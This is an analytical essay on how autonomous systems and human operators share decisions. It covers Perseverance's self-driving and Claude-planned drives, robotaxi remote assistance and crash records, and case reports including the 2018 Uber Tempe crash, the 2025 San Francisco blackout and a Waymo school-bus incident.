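*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) puts the autonomous share of Perseverance's driving at over 90 per cent. But its breakdown, to 11 December 2025, shows that the rover chose its way round obstacles for only 75 per cent of the distance and directly followed the path sent from Earth for another 23 per cent. The higher figure may include drives on which the rover mapped the terrain but didn't use the map to steer. The 75 per cent figure is the better measure of how much authority over steering the rover used.

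Even the lower figure is far above the roughly 5 per cent that collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) gives for the older rovers Spirit and Opportunity. NASA (2026) announced that on 11 October 2026 Perseverance passed Opportunity's record for the longest distance driven on another world. It had covered 45.22 kilometres in about five and a half years, while Opportunity took almost fifteen. Perseverance's longest drive in one sol was 412 metres, and it steered itself for 403 of them.

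The record also suggests that the rover doesn't drive more slowly when it steers itself. It averaged 93 metres an hour when avoiding obstacles and 82 when following a path from Earth. The comparison is imperfect because people may have chosen direct control for the more difficult ground. Sun and colleagues describe a closer comparison from the first campaign, when the rover took 22 driving sols to cover about 1.7 kilometres on the way out and 9 sols on the way back. It had AutoNav throughout the return, but the terrain was also easy and already mapped, so AutoNav doesn't explain the whole difference.

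The rover drives at 93 metres an hour, slow enough that its operators could overrule each turn if there were no signal delay.

People still set the limits on AutoNav, and a cautious limit can leave the rover unable to use it. When Perseverance landed, AutoNav could not drive it up slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit engineers had taken from a test rover's performance in pure sand. This worked on the crater floor. In 2024 the rover reached steeper and rockier ground, and for two months it couldn't use AutoNav at all. Engineers used simulations to find which limits they could relax, and also changed the software. They installed the update in August 2025 but left several new features off because they hadn't finished testing them on the rover on Earth, which had lost some of its motors to another test.

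On another stretch, the ground was so bland that the rover couldn't measure its own movement, which it does by tracking features from one picture to the next. Its safety rules stopped it on two drives. The rover planners knew that the ground was firm and that the rover could free itself after spinning its wheels for up to 20 metres without moving forward. For the next drive, they turned off the usual rule and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. The rule protected the rover in most places but stopped it needlessly here because it didn't take into account what the planners knew about the ground.

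People could also misjudge terrain in advance. Planners choosing a route up the crater rim thought one hill would be easy, but its loose surface gave the wheels little grip and several drives stopped early. They moved the rover towards a side where rocks showed through, and tried driving it backwards and across the slope. AutoNav couldn't have corrected the choice of hill, because it only picks a path through the ground in front of the rover.

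A newer program that lets the rover find its own position may let people plan further ahead. The rover's estimate of its position gets less accurate as it drives, so people have had to check where it is. In February 2026, Perseverance used the program to correct its position without human help by matching its pictures to an orbital map. The program should eventually allow drives of a kilometre or more in a single plan. It runs on a commercial chip with some faulty memory, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts a position only when two results agree.

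### Choosing which rocks to study

Software on the rovers also makes some scientific choices. A program on Opportunity could pick out rocks in the rover's images during long drives and take further pictures of them. *Adaptive sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance rover* (2024) recounts how engineers later developed this program into AEGIS, which chooses targets for ChemCam, a laser instrument on Curiosity that analyses rocks from a distance. Perseverance also has AEGIS.

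Scientists tell AEGIS beforehand what kinds of target they prefer. When the rover reaches a new place, AEGIS finds possible targets in a picture, ranks them by those preferences and points the instrument at the best one. The rover can then start work before anyone on Earth has seen the place.

Each choice of rock sets the rover's task for only a short time. If AEGIS picks an uninteresting rock, the team loses one measurement and can choose another target the next day.

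Filling a sample tube has much more lasting consequences because the rover can't reopen a sealed tube. After the first tube came up almost empty, the team added sols to the procedure so that people could confirm the next tube held a core before the rover sealed it. In 2025, with eight tubes left, engineers developed a way to tip the core out of an unsealed tube in case scientists found a better rock. People controlled sampling more closely than AEGIS's measurements because a bad choice would use up one of the few tubes.

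### The drives that Claude planned

Human rover planners had always placed the waypoints, normally no more than 100 metres apart. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic, had planned on Earth.

According to NASA, Claude analysed orbital images and slope data. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, then drew a continuous path with waypoints. Before sending the resulting commands to Mars, engineers ran them through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables.

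NASA's announcement describes the route as made without input from human route planners and doesn't mention any changes to it. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own work. The engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. In one place, pictures from the ground showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly than the orbital images did, and the rover planners divided the route there more finely.

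Claude hadn't seen those pictures, so the people checking its route had at least one useful source that it lacked, although NASA says the model used the same images and data as human planners. Their correction is a good reason to keep a review at this stage, even if Claude might not have needed that correction had it been given the pictures.

In the AI-planned drive, Claude only proposed a medium-horizon plan. People could change or reject the plan, and AutoNav still steered the rover between waypoints. The engineers had time to check the plan because the rover was standing still. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that they can also use a visualisation tool after a drive to see why the rover took one path over another.

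Both drives went well, and on the second the rover's track closely matched the plan. Two drives are far too few to estimate reliability, since a planner whose routes failed half the time would still have a one-in-four chance of succeeding twice. The drives also tested Claude's routes after people had checked and changed them, so they can't show how Claude would do alone. Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate this method will halve planning time, which could matter more to the mission than a slightly better route. That saving is a forecast, and the time people spend checking would have to be subtracted from it.

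### When nobody answers

In January 2025, wildfires near JPL closed the laboratory, and the team suspended Perseverance's operations for twelve days. The rover collected another rock core the following month. Perseverance can usually stand still for days without danger.

Stopping isn't always enough to keep a rover safe. In 2009 a mistake over a few metres left the Spirit rover permanently stuck in sand. This is one reason Perseverance's operators limit how much its wheels may slip before it must stop and wait for them.

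But Perseverance's mistakes can damage only the rover and its mission, because there are no pedestrians or other traffic around it. Its driving record therefore can't help a regulator estimate how often a self-driving vehicle would injure someone. A stopped rover also doesn't block emergency vehicles, so its operators can take until the next day to work out what went wrong.

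## The operating record of driverless taxis and trucks

Unlike a Mars rover, a robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane may hold up a bus within seconds, so companies that run driverless vehicles keep staff on call to respond when a vehicle signals for guidance.

### Who decides what

The vehicle's software steers, brakes and chooses manoeuvres such as lane changes. If it cannot interpret a situation, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a query to remote staff, whose answer usually affects only the next stretch of the journey. The company decides which streets to serve and in what conditions, and can change these limits for every vehicle at once. In November 2026 Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after California regulators intervened, as Sataua reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

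Driverless trucks and their remote staff divide decisions in much the same way. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the remote specialists at the trucking company Aurora to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. The specialists can give a truck information or advice but can't drive it. If a truck sends them a question and nobody answers, it should make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway.

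Aurora was replying to Edward Markey, a US senator who wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026 to ask how their remote staff worked. The replies, and the report Markey's office published on 31 March, are the most detailed public account of these jobs.

### One request at Waymo

According to Waymo's letter to Markey, its cars send a question when a situation is ambiguous, even if they could confidently continue alone. Software routes the question to an available agent with the right certification. Some questions are simple, such as whether a passenger has left the car dirty. For harder ones, the agent may have to suggest a path around an obstacle.

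The car keeps making its own driving decisions while it waits for an agent's answer, and Waymo says the car resolves the "vast majority" of its questions before an answer arrives. If the agent answers first, the car checks the suggestion against its current sensor data and can then follow, delay or reject it.

In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a route, but the car had detected a cyclist about to cross it and waited. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the agent proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did. After helping a car, an agent returns to a pool to await a question from any car in the fleet. On average, agents answer in "a matter of seconds".

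A Waymo car always keeps the decision, whereas the machines in Scerri and colleagues' model could hand it to a person. The car can request a person's opinion and act before the answer arrives, so a delay does less harm than it did in the office software.

### How the seven companies compare

The table combines the companies' letters with later answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Delay is a signal's one-way travel time.

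| Company | Can remote staff drive? | One-way delay | Where staff work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | No | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | Michigan |
| Motional | No | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back | Nevada |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms | United States |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not given | Texas, California |
| Waymo | No, but can prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad (medians) | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines |
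| Zoox | No | At worst 333 ms | United States |

Tesla is the only company whose staff can take direct control of a car from a distance, which this field calls remote driving. Tesla describes this as a last resort for moving a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. An operator can take over only if the car is stationary or moving at up to 2 mph and its software grants access. The software then limits the speed to 10 mph (16 kilometres an hour). Tesla's staff can also nudge a car forwards or backwards, change its destination and restart its systems.

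Waymo's 2 mph prompt comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to creep forward a short distance, at a fixed steering angle, until it is out of the lane. The agent decides when the car should move but can't steer it freely, so the prompt doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of assistance and driving. By February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

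Preventing remote staff from driving also limits what an intruder could do. In February Markey warned that hostile actors might gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles through overseas centres, according to Capitol Releases. Aurora says its trucks have no remote steering, braking or acceleration. An intruder might still send false advice, but the truck could refuse it. An intruder could do more with Tesla's cars, and the company says its operators must pass several identity checks before they can connect.

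### Qualifications and working conditions

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. All the other companies require a US licence, although Motional exempts a few staff who can't get one because of a disability. Markey's office argues that people who influence driving on American roads should have passed an American test. Waymo says it trains its overseas agents in local road rules and reserves the most complex work, such as responding to collisions, for a team in the United States. Neither side offers error rates for overseas and US agents, which would be better evidence than their licences.

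The companies also schedule and assess their staff differently. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, staff take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Waymo measures how accurately and quickly its agents answer, and immediately withdraws an agent's certification for a mistake. Speed and accuracy may conflict, as they did when Sellner and colleagues had people diagnose failed assembly steps.

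### What the companies withheld

All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles. Waymo says the figure would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It also argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most requests themselves. That is a fair objection to publishing the raw number, but Markey also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan, and Waymo withheld that too.

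Motional instead reported that about 90 per cent of its remote sessions in 2022 were about unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 per cent now. Its software has probably got better at driving around them, but Motional didn't disclose the total number of sessions, so the cars could need more help overall or much less.

Markey also asked about crashes and near misses that remote help had contributed to. Motional reported none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the details as confidential, Aurora repeated that its staff don't operate the trucks, and Tesla didn't answer the question in its letter. Zoox pointed to the crash reports it files with the government, for which it doesn't request confidentiality.

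Waymo paid for an outside audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD. In 2025 TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's remote centres and confirmed that Waymo's practices matched the industry's guidance on remote assistance. Such an audit can establish that remote agents advise the cars and don't drive them, but it doesn't show the public how much the cars depend on the agents.

Several politicians want companies to report more. The AV Safety Data Act, which Markey introduced in the Senate five days before writing to the companies, would make them report mileage, injuries and unplanned stops (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). When his office published the findings, it also promised a bill on where remote staff work, what qualifications they need, how much delay is acceptable and what companies must report (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). In April a California committee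 considered a state bill with requirements for remote assistants and for technicians who deal with incidents on the spot (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1246 (Cortese)*, 2026).

Later proposals respond more to how the cars behave on the street. In July, Kevin Mullin, a congressman from California, introduced a bill to set national procedures for driverless vehicles that meet emergency crews (Maxwell, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*, 2026). Minneapolis has considered going much further by requiring a paid safety monitor in every car (Rogelberg, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles that Minneapolis is considering requiring*, 2026). That would again have a person watch a machine that rarely needs intervention, a task Bainbridge thought people did badly.

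### Forty-three cars to each agent

Only Waymo disclosed how many remote staff it has on duty. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any one time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, both as of 17 February 2026. That is about 43 vehicles per agent.

The number of moving cars per agent available to answer their questions could be higher or lower than 43. Some of the 70 agents are on the team that handles collisions and talks to the police, which leaves fewer for ordinary questions, but some of the 3,000 cars are always charging, parked or under repair. Each agent takes questions from the whole fleet rather than from an assigned group of cars.

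The ratio does limit how much help the cars can get. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars were making more than 400,000 trips a week, so agents could spend at most about 106 seconds on each trip on average. That is too little time for a person to guide a car for most of a journey. But the staffing figures don't show how often agents help. If an answer takes ten seconds, agents could be giving as many as ten answers per trip, or they could be giving one every hundred trips and spending most of their shifts waiting.

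They also can't show what happens when many cars need help together, as in the San Francisco blackout. The 43 isn't a measured fan-out, because Waymo hasn't published how long its cars can run without help or how long each request keeps an agent busy.

### Does the delay matter?

Markey's report treats signal delay as a serious danger and notes that Waymo's delay is two-thirds longer from abroad than within the United States. The concern is justified for remote driving. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make it dangerous, which agrees with the joystick experiment by Chen and colleagues.

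Tesla gave no delay figures. If its link were like Motional's, pictures would take 300 milliseconds to reach the operator and a command would take 80 milliseconds to reach the car. In that time the car would travel 1.7 metres at 10 mph, or about 34 centimetres at 2 mph, plus whatever distance it covered while the operator reacted. At 10 mph, that is far enough to hit someone who steps out from behind a parked van, unless the car's own software brakes first.

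The delay matters much less for advice. Using an agent abroad adds 100 milliseconds each way to an exchange that already takes several seconds, mostly because a person has to look at the scene and think. Waymo says its cars don't request help with avoiding collisions, for which this exchange would be far too slow. Markey acknowledges in his report that no research or federal standard has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

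Markey asked how long a vehicle waits for a person to respond, both on average and at worst, and Waymo answered only for the average. The longest waits would be more informative, because a car that usually gets an answer in five seconds but occasionally waits ten minutes could have a low average and still block a street. Zoox says it tracks how busy its staff are and will bring in more people, move work to another centre or take robotaxis out of service if necessary. Taking cars off the road is probably the most reliable option, because it reduces the number of questions staff have to answer.

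### When advice settles the matter

All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. This claim is most convincing for dangers that the vehicle can detect itself. The Waymo car's sensors had already detected the cyclist, so the car didn't depend on anyone to point the cyclist out.

When the question is about what a scene means, however, the car has little evidence to check the answer against. It asks remote staff whether a road is closed, for example, because its own evidence is unclear. Suppose it estimates a 70 per cent chance that the road is open, and staff answer such questions correctly 98 per cent of the time. If they say the road is open, the car's estimate should rise to about 99 per cent. Going ahead is then sensible, but the car will also go ahead on the rare occasions when staff are wrong. If it rejected such answers, it would have no reason to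 ask.

Markey's office supports its doubts with a federal finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it wrong information. This one case disproves the claim that the software always catches bad advice, but it can't show how often the software misses it. The companies have withheld the records that could show the failure rate.

At May Mobility, when a manoeuvre would take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", the software proposes it, a remote staff member can approve it, and the software checks it again before carrying it out. The person can't force the vehicle to move, and the vehicle apparently shouldn't make the manoeuvre without the person's approval. Both therefore have a veto rather than a purely advisory role.

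The companies are right that their remote staff don't drive, except in Tesla's special case, and that the software can reject what staff suggest. But this safeguard does little when the software can't tell that a suggestion is wrong. In those cases the remote agent is effectively making a medium-horizon decision, and the companies should train and assess agents accordingly.

Some answers also affect later trips. Motional says paths its staff have reviewed can become training data for the whole fleet, so vehicles need less help later. An agent who approves a bad path in a few seconds could influence how other cars drive months later, unless someone checks the examples before the company trains on them.

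### The crash record

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. They had about 182 crashes that injured someone, 82 per cent fewer than the 1,023 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

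| Area | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's rate varies fairly little from place to place, while the human rate in San Francisco is more than three times that in Phoenix. The size of the reduction therefore depends heavily on how accurately Waymo has estimated the human rate.

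It starts with crashes that police recorded in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its service uses, excluding freeways. Then it gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since crowded areas have more crashes. Finally, it raises the injury figure for human drivers, because the US road safety agency estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

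Without the correction in the last step, the human average would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction would still be about 74 per cent, rather than 82. The comparison for serious injuries doesn't use this correction.

Other differences are harder to adjust for. Crashes are more common late at night, and Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because it lacks hourly figures for human mileage. If its taxis drive more late at night than the average car, the comparison is unfair to Waymo. But the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog USA (2026) calls it a "way too low" bar. A sober professional in a new car might be a better standard for a taxi service, but Waymo says no public data exist for taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

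Quartz (2026) reports criticism that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The result therefore can't be extended to country lanes, snow or freeways. The figure for serious injuries is based on only about three Waymo crashes, so a few more could change it a good deal.

### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, did its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities. Waymo's cars were in 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The study period ended in December 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so the results apply to an earlier version of the service.

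The two analyses agree closely on injuries. They appear to differ more in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes and Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. These figures use different measures and cover different years, and Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent definitions of a police-reportable crash may explain the lower figure. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4 per cent above that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

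IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. Nuro told Markey that it had driven 1.7 million autonomous miles without an incident that was its fault. Average drivers on Waymo's streets would have about six injury crashes in that distance, and many of those would be someone else's fault, so Nuro's record is good but short. Aurora's trucks have no comparable public rate, and Waymo's record is a poor substitute because trucks are heavier than taxis and do much of their driving on freeways.

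The researchers also had to read and classify each crash report, and their study, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that IIHS considers federal monitoring inadequate for a large expansion.

### Software, staff and limits together

These crash rates measure a whole service, in which software drove, remote staff were available throughout, and the company chose the streets. Nobody has run the same cars on the same streets without remote help, so we can't tell from the record how many crashes the help prevented or caused. Removing the staff would be dangerous if they stop cars from taking bad paths every day, but only inconvenient if they just get stuck cars moving again, and the crash rates could be identical in both cases.

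Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 404 that average drivers would have had over the same mileage. A person who takes several seconds to answer can't prevent a collision that develops in one or two, so most of that reduction must come from the software and from the company's choice of where to drive. Waymo reports its smallest reduction for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 crashes instead of 169. IIHS found that Waymo's cars were 91 per cent less likely to run into the vehicle ahead but only 40 per cent less likely to be hit from behind, since the software can't brake for the driver behind.

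This is strong evidence for letting the software make short-horizon decisions on these streets. It is much weaker evidence about medium-horizon decisions, such as whether to enter a closed road, because the cars request human help with those. Medium-horizon mistakes also tend to leave a car in the wrong place rather than cause a crash. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched its car, so it leaves out a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for two minutes.

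Waymo could learn much more from its logs. It records every exchange between a car and a human agent, and the car often resolves its question before the agent answers. Waymo could let agents finish answering those questions, then count how often the agent and the car disagreed and record which was right. For harmless questions, such as how to get around a parked van on an empty street, it could delay answers at random and measure how well the cars perform without them.

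## Case reports: failures in the division of decisions

Companies rarely publish records of how their vehicles and staff share decisions, but they may have to hand some over after a death or blocked city streets. Investigators got an unusually complete set after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car's designers had relied on a person to make up for the software's known weaknesses.

### Tempe, 2018

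On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for self-driving tests hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal blame, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

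| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The software reclassifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | It reclassifies her as an unknown object and plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | It can no longer steer round her, and begins a one-second pause |
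| 0.2 | 40 mph | The pause ends and an alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator turns the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the woman had been, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. Its designers also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software rechecked the danger and Uber expected the operator to take over, but the car did not alert the operator that the pause had begun. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car would sound an alarm and slow gently. Braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared from the start of the pause would have cut the impact speed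 from 39 mph to about 17 mph, ignoring the time brakes take to build up.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and looked back at the road about a second before impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors.

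The operator, who had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had to monitor the automation for failures. The NTSB says that "humans are very poor at this task", much as Bainbridge had argued. The car controlled its own steering and braking until they were most needed, then left a short-horizon decision to the operator with a fifth of a second's warning, far less than even the fastest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' review.

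Months earlier, in autumn 2017, Uber's managers had made that person's job harder by cutting the crew from two people to one, which let the company run more test cars. They filmed the operators but seldom checked the footage, even though they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in the checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

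Uber stopped its road tests after the crash. It resumed them in December 2018, and a year later it still drove only a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, and a camera sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed, and it braked without the pause, even when braking could only soften the impact. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. This result is encouraging, but engineers who already know what went wrong in a crash should be able to make the software avoid it in simulation.

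### The San Francisco blackout

The Tempe car requested help too late, whereas Waymo's cars requested it too often on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco that day, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes a car first asked a remote agent to confirm that it should go. Waymo had told Markey that its cars usually resolve their own questions before an agent replies. At the dark signals, however, cars that asked waited for the answer, so the agent made a medium-horizon decision that the car could often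 have made itself.

This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 pm requests rose far above normal, agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at 5:55 pm. Over the whole period its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, they couldn't proceed without outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops the car drove on by itself, and after the rest people had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

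*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which gives the city's side, identifies 42 separate incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third delayed a public transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

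Emergency dispatchers also had to wait for Waymo's staff. They called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of one 53-minute call on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides, because the suspension didn't move the cars that were already stuck.

Waymo attributes the trouble to the scale of the outage and to a confirmation rule it had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure", because the company couldn't help so many cars at once, and argued that it should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have problems.

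Waymo's own timeline mostly supports Koopman. The company had started recalling cars at about 3 pm because its buildings had lost power, yet it kept taking passengers for nearly an hour after the requests surged. In its defence, the cars had crossed dark signals without notable trouble until then. But the city had seen a similar problem in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, totalling 38 minutes, and got no effective response until the mayor texted the company.

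Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there need to ask less often. These changes give the cars more authority over a decision they could usually make. They would help less in an earthquake, when cars might also have to ask about rubble, broken roads and evacuation routes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that city supervisors at a March hearing doubted that Waymo's promised changes were enough. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that companies test with city agencies and update as their fleets grow.

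### What a car should do while it waits

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that the blackout shows why the minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard for how safe the stopped car must be. A car that drives on safely while waiting for an answer to its question, or reaches a minimal risk condition, belongs at Level 4 on SAE's scale. If it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label.

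Waymo describes its system as Level 4. The label matters because Level 3 relies on a person to take over, and the closest thing to a driver in a robotaxi is a remote agent who may have other cars waiting.

A new label wouldn't clear a junction, though. A short pause at a dark signal is reasonable, since a human driver would also stop and look. The problem is an unlimited pause where the harm grows with every minute. A car at the front of a junction may have nowhere to pull over, so a useful floor would have to apply earlier. The car could send its request while it still has a safe place to wait, or set a time limit after which it treats the junction as a four-way stop.

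A time limit would have left many more decisions to the cars once the agents fell behind. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars would have handled them, but this evidence is weaker than it seems because an agent had confirmed some of the crossings.

Smith also speculates about why the agents couldn't keep up. The local phone network might have failed, the cars might have rejected the agents' suggestions, or Waymo might have been bad at sorting and assigning requests. The last explanation best fits Waymo's later description of a backlog. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff had to free them in the right order, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

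A rough calculation suggests that a shortage of staff doesn't fully explain the delay. If Waymo had 70 agents on duty, as it did two months later, and each answer took 30 seconds, they could have given 8,400 answers an hour, more than the number of dark signals the cars crossed all day. The agents were also serving other cities, and some requests must have taken much longer, so this doesn't prove that Smith is right. But the handling of the queue is worth investigating before anyone concludes that Waymo only needs more agents.

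### A school bus in Austin

Three weeks after the answers in San Francisco came too late, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, received a timely but incorrect answer.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB account, describes a school bus that had stopped to pick up children at about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both stop arms, signs that swing out from the side of the bus. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

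Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had gone by, the agent answered no. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed it, but nobody was hurt.

After the incident, Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence, and whether the agent had seen outdated pictures because of a slow connection. The NTSB says the agent was in Novi, Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines can't explain this mistake. It is still unknown why the agent answered no.

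The car could formally reject the agent's answer, but in practice the agent made this medium-horizon decision. The car had already stopped, as the law required. One word from the human agent then overrode its decision to stop, even though its sensors were presumably still detecting the stop arms.

How much a car should rely on such an answer depends on the harm a mistake could do. Suppose the car estimates a 70 per cent chance that the signals are active, and agents answer this question correctly 98 per cent of the time. After a "no", the chance is still about 4.5 per cent. That risk would be acceptable when deciding whether a parked van is about to leave, but it seems far too high when children may be crossing. If a second agent independently gave the same answer, the chance would fall to about 0.1 per cent. A simpler rule would let agents tell the car to stay where it is, but not clear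 it to move while its own sensors suggest that a stop arm is extended. The car would sometimes wait unnecessarily behind an empty bus, but the delay would do little harm.

Waymo had already tried to fix its cars' behaviour around school buses. On 10 December 2025 it told the federal road safety agency that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update. By then Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Austin's school district reported another incident two days after the one on 12 January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one more on 25 March.

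So the update didn't solve the whole problem, and Koopman concludes the same in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Updating the driving software wouldn't necessarily make the remote staff more accurate. In its preliminary account, NTSB had not determined the probable cause or recommended any changes, and Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### Freeway work zones, 2026

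When repeated fixes don't work, a regulator can remove the situation in which the mistakes happen, as California did with Waymo's freeway service in November 2026.

On 18 May, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. The company paused its freeway rides that month. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones, and that it resumed the rides later in the year. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, had also imposed restrictions and required corrective action.

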